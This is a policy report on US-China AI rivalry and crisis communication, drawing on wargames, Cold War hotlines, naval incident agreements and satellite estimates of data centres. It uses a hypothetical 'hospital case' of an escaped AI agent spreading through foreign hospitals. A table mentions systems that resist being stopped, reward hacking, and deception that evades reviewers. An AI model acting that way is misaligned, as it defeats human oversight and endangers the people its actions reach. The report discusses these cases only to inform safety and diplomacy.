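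The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. In the analysis that supports it best, each step behind raises the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, which would move a player from a 50 per cent chance of choosing unsafely to 57 per cent. A rival needs two unsafe rounds against a safe player to get one step ahead. The result is barely significant, with a p-value of 0.048 against a cut-off of 0.05, and the p-value rises to 0.113 if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice.

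Even then, the estimate applies to players after a round in which both had chosen safe. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, the same analysis gives the opposite result, with leaders more inclined to choose unsafe again. In a simpler version, which assumes that position affects everyone alike, leaders also play slightly less safely, though not significantly so. One likely reason is that players get ahead by choosing unsafe, so those who do so habitually tend to be in the lead. Race winners did choose unsafe more often than losers.

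Imitation is also hard to separate from the fear of losing, because a rival's unsafe choice both sets an example and puts a safe player half a step behind. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they found these patterns by exploring the data after their original predictions had failed, and that the patterns do not establish cause and effect.

They also built a model in which players copy successful strategies. When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, the model favours players who are always unsafe. At 60 per cent it favours those who start unsafe and then copy their rival, and at 90 per cent those who start safe and then copy. The model matches the data reasonably well, but only with a lot of randomness. In the best-fitting version, a player comparing strategies would switch to one that earned 50 points more only about 62 per cent of the time. The researchers chose the strategies after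 seeing how people had played, so the fit illustrates their explanation but doesn't independently test it.

### Showing a laggard how far behind it is

Because every player saw everything, the experiment cannot show what would have happened if the gap had been hidden. Testing this would take at least three groups: pairs who see each other's progress, pairs who see only each other's choices, and pairs who see neither. The experiment varied only private risk, which made little difference, and did not vary the factors that seemed to matter. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing transparency and monitoring next, along with commitments and co-ordinated slowdowns.

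Players responded more consistently to what their rival had just done than to how far ahead it was. Ruhl's proposed notices of large training runs would mostly show a government its rival's position. Evidence that the rival had completed its safety tests, or had delayed a release to fix a fault, would show its conduct. If governments reacted as these volunteers did, they would tend to match the care or corner-cutting they saw, so openness would help only when it revealed good conduct.

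A careful laggard that learned it was behind might become somewhat less careful, but the evidence is thin and the effect is small. The experiment's rules may exaggerate the effect, because only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was going to lose anyway risked nothing by choosing the unsafe option. A real laggard can be hurt by its own accident or the leader's. On the other hand, the volunteers stood to lose only a couple of pounds, and a government that thinks its survival is at stake might take far bigger risks.

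Each player also decided alone, within two minutes, against an anonymous stranger, whereas a government decides through ministries that disagree with each other, faces the same rival for decades, and can telephone that rival. The experiment is better evidence of how competition influences individuals than governments, and those individuals perhaps include the managers who decide whether a company has time for another week of tests.

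### Crisis games with only one side in the room

Simulated crises use better-informed players, but organisers usually run each one only a few times and have no comparison group. The largest set is from RAND, an American research organisation, where Rich Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios about AGI, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total. That is about six two-hour games per scenario, with about 13 players in each game.

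The players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. RAND gives them a crisis, and they recommend a response. Everyone plays on the American side, so if the players proposed a hotline call to Beijing, the organisers would have to invent the reply. The games can therefore show whether well-informed people think of making the call, but not whether it would work.

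The scenario closest to the hospital case is in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). In four runs, players faced a cyberattack they could not attribute and received new information about it in the second turn. A real government might wait days for such information or never get it, and getting it early is much of the reason for having an incident channel. Because the scenario delivers the information on schedule, it leaves out the difficulty of obtaining it. A more useful version for studying incident channels would give players the information only if they asked the other side for it, and would sometimes make it false.

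*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that, in another scenario, players who saw an advantage in being first to AGI urged a more aggressive American response. This fits the formal models, in which higher stakes make competitors less careful. But the players brought their own beliefs to the exercise, and someone who already favours a hard line on China may be more inclined to believe in a decisive advantage, so the belief might not have caused the recommendation. Organisers could test this by telling some groups that the advantage was real and others that it was not.

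RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, which covers seven games played between June 2025 and April 2026, shows the effect of a scenario's design most clearly. In the scenario, China ran a covert influence campaign that exploited American anger about jobs lost to AI and fears about its safety, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart. RAND recommends faster attribution, better information sharing between agencies, and closer work with AI developers, state officials and allies.

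Those main recommendations do not include contact with Beijing, because the designers had made China the culprit and a call would probably have produced a denial. If they had written the same events as an accident or the work of a third party, a call might have been the most valuable step the players could take. The absence of a hotline from the players' solutions therefore reflects the plot more than the value of hotlines. The difficulty with attribution is more informative, since it arose even though the scenario had a definite culprit.

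Players in these games often ask to know more about what others are doing. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes capabilities that include monitoring the spread of dangerous technology, early warning of biological threats, and more intelligence and counterintelligence. A government can build most of these without a rival's consent. These findings are useful support for situational awareness as a goal, but they reflect people's opinions after two hours of play. They don't show that players who had such capabilities made better decisions.

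European officials have played a version in which no state is the attacker. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model with government backing, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. A case like this would be good for testing a warning between rival powers, but these exercises again put the players inside a single government, where they could practise their domestic response. Their main strength is that the players hold the kind of job that would matter in a real emergency.

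### Games in which someone plays the rival

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise about AGI developed by China. Some participants represented China, and others represented American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department. They argued over how to verify intelligence, what response would be proportionate, and how to contain the danger. When participants play China, its moves can depend on what the Americans do, which is not fully possible with a script. But those participants are guessing how Chinese leaders would behave, and if they guess wrong, communication in the game may succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to how China would act.

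In Intelligence Rising, an older tabletop game, players represent governments, including China's, and AI developers such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build transformative AI. Its organisers drew their lessons from 43 games, which makes it unusually well tested for a game of this kind. However, those lessons come from structured interviews with the three lead facilitators about what they had seen over nearly four years. Experienced facilitators are good at spotting recurring strategies, but their recollections are less suited to measuring whether games with more contact between rivals ended better. Players already inclined to co-operate would also probably have made more contact anyway, so the contact itself may not explain a better ending.

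RAND is also studying how the race itself could lead to an attack. It uses its Breakwater game, described in *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), to examine when competitors would use cyberattacks, military force or other means to slow a rival's progress towards AGI. RAND also uses it to study how competitors' beliefs about the pace of AI affect their appetite for risk, and what makes the competition more or less stable. The theory of deterrence by sabotage depends on the answers, and so far it has rested mostly on argument.

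Breakwater is a game and not a mathematical model, so it does not produce a probability of war. RAND describes its results from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. Players in a game about preventive attacks are also likely to give those attacks more thought than busy officials with many other options would, so the number of attacks in the game would be a poor guide to how often governments would launch them. Differences between plays could be more informative. For example, if teams attacked less often when they could question each other about a suspicious data centre, that would be some evidence that a channel for such questions helps prevent attacks, provided the organisers had chosen at random which teams could use it.

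The same method would work for the hospital case. Organisers could run it 20 times with different teams playing Washington and Beijing, give half the pairs a working line to each other, and compare how often the victim retaliated. Twenty runs would detect only a large effect, and recruiting that many senior officials would be difficult.

Language models could supply far more simulated crises by playing both governments. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that AI will transform wargaming, but warns that such players may be biased by their design or training data. They also invent facts, especially over long games, and usually sound confident when they do. Any bias in a model is present in every game it plays, so a thousand of its games can't substitute for games played by a thousand different cabinets. The model also has no career or country to lose. Even if a hotline kept the peace in every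 game, that would mainly be evidence about the model. That evidence would matter more to a government that relied on the same model for advice during a crisis.

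## The historical record of hotlines, incident agreements and shared safety methods

Simulated crises seldom include a real opponent, who might ignore a call, lie, or tell the truth. Rival governments have dealt with real opponents since 1963 through hotlines, rules for ships and aircraft, and advance notices of missile launches. How often they used these channels is fairly well known, but the effects are much harder to determine.

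### The Moscow-Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American and Soviet leaders wrote to each other through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages took many hours to arrive. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020) describes President Kennedy's advisers guessing at Moscow's intentions from contradictory letters. Ruhl recounts that the Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his telegrams by Western Union messenger and could only hope the messenger would not stop on the way. Talks on a direct line had stalled earlier that year, but they moved quickly after the crisis, and the two governments signed an agreement in June 1963.

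The hotline between Washington and Moscow carried text. Teleprinters in the Pentagon and the Kremlin printed each message in the sender's language, and the recipient translated it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, the two countries decided against a telephone because text gave leaders time to read carefully before they replied. Operators tested the line every day.

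Historians have ready access to the hotline messages from only one crisis, the Six-Day War of June 1967, in which the superpowers backed opposite sides. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) examines the 19 messages that the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged. Neither man used the line in the three weeks of mounting tension before the war, when it might have helped most. Kosygin's first message came six hours after the fighting began, and diplomats could have delivered the same content a few hours later. Simon and Simon suspect that the Soviet leadership had drafted it before the war as a diversion.

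The hotline did more good over the next few days. On 6 June, Johnson complained to Kosygin about Soviet press reports that American forces were taking part in the war, and said Moscow knew where the American carriers were. Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean, which had seen no American planes in the fighting, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet media. But Kosygin never told Johnson about the inquiry, so American diplomats went on rebutting a charge Moscow had already dropped.

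Two days later, Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin about an attack on the American ship *Liberty*. Kosygin passed the news to Egypt and told Johnson so. The United States also used the line during the war to explain fleet movements that Moscow might have taken as hostile. The *Liberty* message is probably the nearest Cold War equivalent of the American message in the hospital case. It was factual and concerned the sender's own forces, and the Soviet navy was close enough to compare it with what its ships could see.

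On 10 June, Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped fighting within hours. Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast, but in his messages he made no counter-threat and told Kosygin that Israel had accepted a ceasefire and was about to stop. The two leaders exchanged six messages in a little over three hours, and the fighting ended. Miller points out that Israel had by then captured the Golan Heights and was prepared to stop anyway. A KGB officer met an American official for lunch that day to find out how Washington would react if Soviet forces intervened, but the leaders' exchange had moved so fast that his report could no longer affect the decision.

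Johnson later told Kosygin that their messages had helped to ease the situation. Simon and Simon could only partly confirm this, and they give more credit to the level-headed American response than to the hotline.

By one count, Washington or Moscow used the hotline in 11 known episodes during the Cold War, though neither government has released an official list. Some of these messages were meant to apply pressure, as Henry Kissinger wrote of his own use of the line during the India-Pakistan war of 1971. In 1979 President Carter sent what he called the sharpest message of his presidency, about the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but Soviet troops stayed. The following year he warned Moscow of "serious consequences" if it invaded Poland, according to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*. Moscow did not invade, but it may have had other reasons.

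### Notices of accidents and missile launches

The hotline gave leaders a way to talk but did not oblige them to say anything. The Accident Measures Agreement of 1971 added duties, which *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) sets out. The United States and the Soviet Union had to notify each other of accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incidents involving a nuclear detonation, and of interference with their missile-warning systems. They also had to announce missile launches that would leave their own territory in the other's direction. The duty to report accidents has never faced its main test, because no accidental nuclear explosion is known to have occurred.

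Launch notices have a much longer record. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have each had to announce every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead, giving the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notices go through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in the two capitals, staffed by translators and technical experts. A working group in Congress had proposed "crisis control centres" in 1983, but the centers that opened in 1988 had a more routine job, and leaders continued to use the hotline for emergencies.

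Alberque and colleagues found no reported interruption in the launch notices, despite the war in Ukraine and the collapse of most arms control between the two countries. They add that most information about compliance is confidential. Because of the notices, a warning officer who sees a missile rise from the announced area at the announced time has good reason to think it is a test. An attacker could announce a false test as cover, but a surprise nuclear attack would probably need far more missiles than a test.

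More ambitious plans failed. In 2000 the two governments agreed to open a centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early-warning data around the clock. It could have helped with errors like the one in 1995, when Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile. The plan ran into disputes over missile defence, funding, liability and tax, and the centre never opened. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail because the two sides do not share enough interests. The record supports this, but launch notices take little effort to send, so their survival does not show that either government would keep up a more demanding form of openness.

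In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the system to cyber incidents. They agreed to send notices through the risk reduction centres and set up a direct line between senior officials in the White House and the Kremlin. The best-known message came in 2016, when the Obama administration protested to Moscow about interference in the American presidential election. eNCA reports that Obama used the leaders' hotline, which had become a secure email link by 2008, but according to other press accounts the message went through the cyber channel. The message was a complaint about a deliberate act, and nobody outside Moscow knows whether it prevented anything further, so it provides little evidence about how a cyber line would work after an accident.

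### The Incidents at Sea agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped each other, shone lights at each other's bridges and staged mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed while flying low past the aircraft carrier USS *Essex*, and the bomber's crew died. The United States proposed talks that year, and the Soviet Union accepted in late 1970. The two navies' leaders signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

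The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union regulated conduct but did not limit the number or type of ships. Captains had to stay well clear of each other and avoid disrupting formations or flight operations. The agreement banned simulated attacks, and a protocol the next year extended the ban to simulated attacks on non-military ships. Each side had to give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities at sea, and complaints went through the naval attachés in each capital, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The two navies also created a system of signals for their crews and met every year to review incidents. They did not resolve a dispute over fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, which Moscow wanted and the US Navy refused.

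Vice Admiral John Weinel, who led the American side at the first review in 1973, told his delegation not to gather intelligence, to accept that the Russians might be right, and to be completely honest. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) recounts that Weinel then lied, for reasons he never understood, to Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev. The airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, but Weinel said the Americans were still searching it, and Alekseyev went around Washington praising his honesty.

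The reviews survived much worse relations. In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the US Navy complained about eight incidents involving the *Harlan County*, a landing ship observing Soviet exercises. Navy leaders considered postponing that year's meeting. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, talked them out of it by pointing out that the review was where they could seek redress. Two weeks later the Americans were in Moscow, where their hosts kept reminding them that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The Americans skipped the lavish outings.

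American officials also described conduct changing after complaints. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships harassed American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. The US Navy protested under the agreement, and Admiral Sylvester Foley recalled that the harassment stopped. Navy Secretary John Lehman said that year that the Soviet navy had dropped several practices after the Americans raised them at the annual reviews. He added that, after Soviet complaints, American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers.

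The incident counts are weaker evidence. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, states that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years, but he takes the figures from an article by a retired American admiral. The United States and the Soviet Union also signed nearly a dozen agreements at the same summit, so better relations in general may also have reduced incidents. However, better relations cannot easily explain why nearly 150 American and Soviet warships had no serious incidents when they gathered in the eastern Mediterranean in October 1973, during another Arab-Israeli war. Nor can they easily explain the Soviet navy's retreat in 1983, one of the tensest years of the Cold War.

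The agreement probably worked largely because of the people who ran it. Both navies had lost men and equipment to reckless manoeuvres, and officers on each side understood the other's problems. The Soviet navy also valued having a direct relationship with the US Navy, which the Soviet army did not have. Few of these conditions would hold automatically for AI. Most people who understand frontier models work for companies, and a company may hope to gain from a rival's accident.

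The agreement does not restrain a government that wants to intimidate. In February 2017 a Russian attack aircraft passed within 200 yards of the destroyer USS *Porter* at more than 500 knots. That November a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane over the Black Sea, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Alberque and colleagues also list 1994, 2004 and 2014 as years without a review, and the U.S. Navy held none in 2020 because of the pandemic. But delegations met again after each gap, including in 2021.

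### The lines between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China signed a Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998 and agreed on a telephone link between their leaders that April. The maritime agreement copied the yearly confidential meetings of the 1972 accord but left out its system of signals, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The two militaries set up a defence telephone link in 2008 and added video in 2015.

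Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, collect the main occasions on which American officials tried to reach Chinese counterparts in a crisis.

| Year | What had happened | What became of the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, by mistake according to Washington | President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days |
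| 2001 | An American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island | China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledged American radio messages, then ignored them |
| 2020 | Chinese commanders feared a surprise American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley got through and reassured his counterpart |
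| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan | The US defence secretary and Milley could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refused a call on the defence link |

Elmgren and Koh give a harsher account of 2001, in which a call on the leaders' line also went unanswered. Both accounts may be right, since the ambassador used a different route. Elmgren and Koh also note that China never formally suspended the defence link in 2022 or 2023. After Pelosi's visit, it cancelled several related military dialogues, including the maritime consultations, but simply left the link unused.

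The defence link requires 48 hours' notice, so it is a poor emergency line even when both sides want to talk. In the hospital case, the call would take place two days after the developer discovered the escape, and by then Beijing would probably have decided what the intrusion meant.

Only the 2020 contact clearly worked. According to Ruhl, Milley allegedly told his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead of time if the United States were going to attack. Freeman and McFarland suggest that China welcomed the call because it thought an attack might be imminent and wanted to know. They also give some of the credit to unofficial contacts, through which American defence officials had learned that Beijing was worried, so Milley knew before he called what he needed to explain. In 2023, by contrast, the Chinese defence ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for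 a conversation.

An AI accident could resemble either case. If an unknown AI agent were still spreading through Chinese hospitals, officials in Beijing would badly want to know how many copies existed and how to stop them, just as they wanted information in 2020. But the accident would also resemble the embassy bombing, when the United States had caused harm on what China considered its own ground and wanted to explain that it was a mistake. China's leader would not take the call, which delayed the explanation for days.

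### "Seatbelts for speeders"

Freeman and McFarland report that Chinese leaders distrust these lines, regarding them as "seatbelts for speeders" that make it safer for the United States to take risks near China. On this view, the real danger comes from American spy planes and warships off the Chinese coast. Agreeing on how to handle collisions would mean accepting their presence and might encourage more of it.

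The objection is a logically sound argument about risk compensation, but Freeman and McFarland cite no evidence that the lines led American commanders to order more flights.

Beijing also sees advantages in silence. Freeman and McFarland describe Chinese strategic writing in which a crisis is a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, and quick reassurance would waste it. Some Chinese scholars add that the openness that suited Washington and Moscow, which were roughly equal, is too risky for a weaker power. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University argues that China gives higher priority to building its ability to retaliate and keeping it secret than to reassuring a rival.

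Part of the delay is organisational. Junior Chinese officials risk accusations of foreign influence if they deal directly with another government, so nobody answers until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. This happens even when China wants to reply. Freeman and McFarland take one possible remedy from Ruhl, a text line on which a duty officer can acknowledge a message without giving a substantive reply. The sender would at least know that someone in Beijing had the information.

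American officials have made the opposite complaint about such agreements. Pedrozo, a retired naval lawyer who was involved in the 1998 negotiations, opposed a full Incidents at Sea agreement with China because it would treat the Chinese navy as an equal. He also thought it would miss most of the problem. In 2009 two Chinese cargo ships, directed by government vessels, tried to snag a cable that the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* was towing, then stopped in front of the ship. A navy-to-navy agreement would not have covered the cargo ships. An AI agreement between governments would have the same gap if it left out systems that companies run.

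The "seatbelts" objection applies less well to AI accidents than to surveillance flights. Beijing could accept a message about an escaped AI agent without endorsing an American presence near China. But a developer that expected diplomats to resolve the disputes its accidents caused might run riskier tests. Domestic penalties for causing an accident would reduce this temptation, provided they did not punish the company for reporting it.

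Freeman and McFarland recommend that Washington keep seeking regular, low-profile contacts, including unofficial ones, that Beijing is less likely to cancel in protest. They cite the quiet talks that American and Chinese officials held from the 1950s until Kissinger's visit to China in 1971, although neither government recognised the other. The meetings may have been little more than organised shouting matches, but they are credited with reducing the danger of war at several points.

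The American-Soviet record supports this advice better than the American-Chinese one does. The Soviet naval reviews continued after the invasion of Afghanistan, while Beijing cancelled the maritime consultations after Pelosi's visit, though they later resumed. The Watch's *U.S., China seek direct military communications to 'deconflict and de-escalate'* (2025) mentions an April 2025 round in Shanghai that focused on unsafe behaviour by Chinese ships and aircraft. Routine contact with China has therefore been interrupted but fairly easy to restart, a better record than that of the crisis lines.

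China also gives advance notice of some missile launches. It has had a launch notification agreement with Russia since 2009, and in 2024 it notified several countries, including the United States, before firing an intercontinental missile over the Pacific. It has so far refused a formal agreement of this kind with the United States, citing operational security and fear of intelligence gathering.

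### Separating a channel from the times that produced it

Governments tend to create channels just after a crisis, when they are already trying to improve relations. The 1963 hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the 1972 naval agreement came out of a summit. Freeman and McFarland find that China also often negotiates new lines once a crisis is over and treats the negotiation as a way to repair relations. Talks on the 1998 leaders' line, for example, began after a confrontation over Taiwan in 1996. If the years after a channel opens are calmer, the channel itself may have contributed little.

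The bias can also run the other way. The countries that need hotlines most are also most likely to clash, so a simple comparison would make hotlines look useless or even harmful. North and South Korea have 33 telephone lines between them, and the North stopped answering for nearly two years from February 2016. Neither the tension between the two countries nor the fact that they keep reconnecting the lines shows whether the lines help or do harm.

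Crises that never happened are harder still to count. If Milley's call stopped Chinese commanders from putting their forces on alert, there was no alert to record, and the commanders might have stayed calm without the call. A traceable sequence of events is better evidence than a count of years without a crisis. In June 1967 Johnson made a specific complaint, Moscow checked it with its ships, and the accusations stopped. Scholars can follow each step because the messages and some Soviet accounts are public. Winkler's story of the Korean airliner describes the same kind of sequence, although it comes only from American officers.

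Such sequences show that a message can correct a particular false belief or stop a particular dangerous practice, but not that any hotline prevented a war. The narrower finding is still useful for an AI incident channel, because its messages would mainly have to correct false beliefs.

### Locks for an enemy's weapons

CSET notes that during the Cold War, the United States developed permissive action links and offered to share them with the Soviet Union. These locks keep a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code, which guards against its use by a rogue officer, a terrorist or a confused ally. The offer served American interests because a Soviet weapon fired without orders could have destroyed an American city.

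American officials made the purpose of the locks on their nuclear weapons public in the early 1960s but kept the detailed designs secret. A competent weapons laboratory that knew the principle could build its own lock. It would have good reason to, because a lock from Washington might contain a hidden way for Washington to disable the weapon. The idea was therefore much easier to share than the hardware, and an American offer is not evidence that Soviet engineers installed an American device.

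Making a rival's weapons safer also makes them more usable. A government that fears unauthorised use may keep its warheads in guarded stores, away from the units that would fire them, but good locks let it deploy them on submarines and aircraft and with front-line troops. If, for illustration, a lock cut the risk of unauthorised use by 90 per cent for each deployed weapon, the rival would have to deploy ten times as many weapons before the total risk returned to its old level. But the lock would not stop the rival from using those additional weapons deliberately. Sharing would therefore benefit the United States if it mainly feared a Soviet accident, but might harm it if it mainly feared a Soviet attack.

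### Testing methods as locks

CSET suggests several areas of AI safety that American, Chinese and Russian experts could discuss. These areas differ a good deal in how much they would help the recipient build or field better systems. The table applies the logic of the locks to five of them.

| Area | What it could prevent | What else it could make easier |
|---|---|---|
| Failsafe mechanisms | A system that keeps running after its operators want it stopped | Giving the system more freedom, because operators expect to be able to stop it |
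| Reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the intended task | An agent that cheats or causes damage to reach its goal | Training more capable agents, which also benefit from accurate scoring |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | Failures when a system meets something it was not trained on | Using drones and other weapons in new places |
| Oversight of systems whose work people cannot fully check | Errors or deception that reviewers would miss | Handing over larger and more sensitive tasks |
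| Procedures for testing and validation | The release of a system with a hidden fault | Releasing a system sooner once it has passed |

Failsafe mechanisms are the closest match to the nuclear locks, because they add little to what an AI system can do and other countries benefit if they work. Military rivals have the most reason to be wary of sharing robustness methods, because a drone that copes with bad weather and unfamiliar terrain is more useful in war. CSET gives a less sensitive example, proposing joint work on standards for checking the systems in autonomous vehicles. Both countries want fewer crashes, although some of the methods would presumably also work for military vehicles.

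Testing is different because a test finds a fault without repairing it. A rival that learns how to check whether an agent can escape may discover that its own agents can, and delay their release. The same test could also reassure a hesitant commander that a system is ready. Sharing a good test now would mainly slow deployment if most current systems would fail it, and mainly speed deployment if most would pass. Rivals could therefore start with tests for abilities that worry both of them and that today's safeguards handle badly.

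Governments could also share a test the way they might share the principle behind a lock, by describing the procedure and the failing score but withholding the prompts that worked. Each side's engineers would then write their own version. This would take extra time, but neither side would have to run a rival's software inside a sensitive system.

CSET warns that such sharing could be one-sided or open to exploitation, and recommends modest early exchanges to find out whether it would be. The United States could not easily check whether a Soviet warhead carried a lock. A testing method can be easier to check, at least for models that the rival's developers have released. American engineers can run the agreed test on a public Chinese model and compare their results with what the Chinese side reported, and Chinese engineers can do the same with an American model.

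## What rivals can learn about each other's AI

A government can test a rival's public models, but much of what worries it is hidden. Intelligence services had the same difficulty with atomic bombs, bombers, missiles and germ weapons, and they sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated what their rivals had.

### Wrong estimates before AI

Fear of a German atomic bomb helped launch the Manhattan Project. Germany had a uranium project, but by mid-1942 its leaders had decided against the huge industrial effort a bomb would take. The Americans became confident of this only in November 1944, when an intelligence team called Alsos found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos at the end of that year after hearing that Germany had given up. His colleagues stayed, and the United States tested its bomb the following July, when it was still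 fighting Japan and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union.

At a Moscow air show in July 1955, Soviet bombers apparently flew past the crowd, circled out of sight and flew past again, so foreign observers counted more bombers than there were. American analysts forecast that the Soviets would have several hundred heavy bombers within a few years, and Congress paid for more B-52s. From July 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet air bases. The photographs showed far fewer aircraft than the forecasts implied, which helped President Eisenhower resist calls for a bigger build-up.

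The next false alarm followed the launch of Sputnik in 1957, when American analysts thought the Soviet Union might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. The first successful spy satellites, called Corona, then photographed far more Soviet territory than the U-2 had, and by September 1961 the estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was well ahead but still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that better information about Soviet plans would have made such a large arsenal unnecessary.

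Better knowledge seems to have calmed the race most in 1956, when the president already doubted the forecasts. By 1961 the missile programme had supporters in Congress, the air force and industry, and a new president had promised to close the gap. American officials announced their superiority in October 1961, and within a year the Soviet Union was secretly installing missiles in Cuba. Many historians think Khrushchev was partly trying to make up for the weakness that satellites had exposed. In some formal models of races, a side that is behind and badly fears losing may also gamble.

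Western governments underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then greatly expanded its programme, much of it inside institutes that also did civilian research. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident, but the West grasped the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, another senior official who left later, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were secretly doing the same, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969.

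Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, attribute intelligence failures to analysts lacking time, lacking data or clinging to an established view of the world. All three problems could affect estimates of a rival's AI. A large data centre is about as easy to photograph as a bomber base, but a model, like a germ culture, can be developed in an ordinary-looking civilian building and carried away unseen.

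### Data centres from above

AI chips give off so much heat that the equipment for removing it usually sits outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has used this to build a public database of large sites, and its *Methodology* explains how. Its researchers look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They count the cooling units and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove. They then allow for heat from lighting and power supplies to get the power available to the computers, and divide that by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server, to get the number of chips.

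The seven cooling towers at one Google building in Nebraska, each with two 5.5-metre fans, implied 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Most estimates are rougher. Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so a site it puts at 100 MW would usually have between about 70 and 140 MW. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, then realised that the building was far too small.

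The same methods work in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. The researchers judged that the first building was running in June 2025 because coloured streaks in the image showed its fans turning. In March 2026 they saw water vapour above the first building's cooling towers but none above a second building, which still had a crane over it. By May the second building's fans were turning too, and cars were parked outside. In August 2026 the site had an estimated 170 MW of computing power and the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

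Estimating a site's computing capacity from its electrical power requires knowing which chips it uses. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1.2 kilowatts with Epoch AI's general allowance for servers and other equipment. If Horinger's 170 megawatts fed H100s, the site would hold about 140,000 of them. Epoch AI's much lower figure assumes that Huawei filled the buildings with its own less efficient Ascend chips. If that is right, an analyst who assumed H100s would overestimate the site's capacity by about 70 per cent, even with accurate photographs.

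Coverage is improving quickly. The database started with 13 American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and had 86 sites by September 2026. On 3 December it covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be between 30 and 79 per cent. Some of the rest is in small data centres that together hold a lot of capacity. Some is in buildings with no visible cooling fans, such as Amazon's standard design, which can still house tens of thousands of chips.

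Chinese data centres are harder to map than American ones. American developers have to file permits for backup generators and building work, and local governments often put the documents online. In China, researchers rely more on satellite images and official announcements. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treated the available figures on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, and left China out of a chart of planned sites because they had too little information. Beijing, by contrast, can read many American permits for free and buy commercial satellite images. It could also learn from private analysts who sell estimates of data-centre construction to businesses, one of whom appears in FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

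### Chips, sold and smuggled

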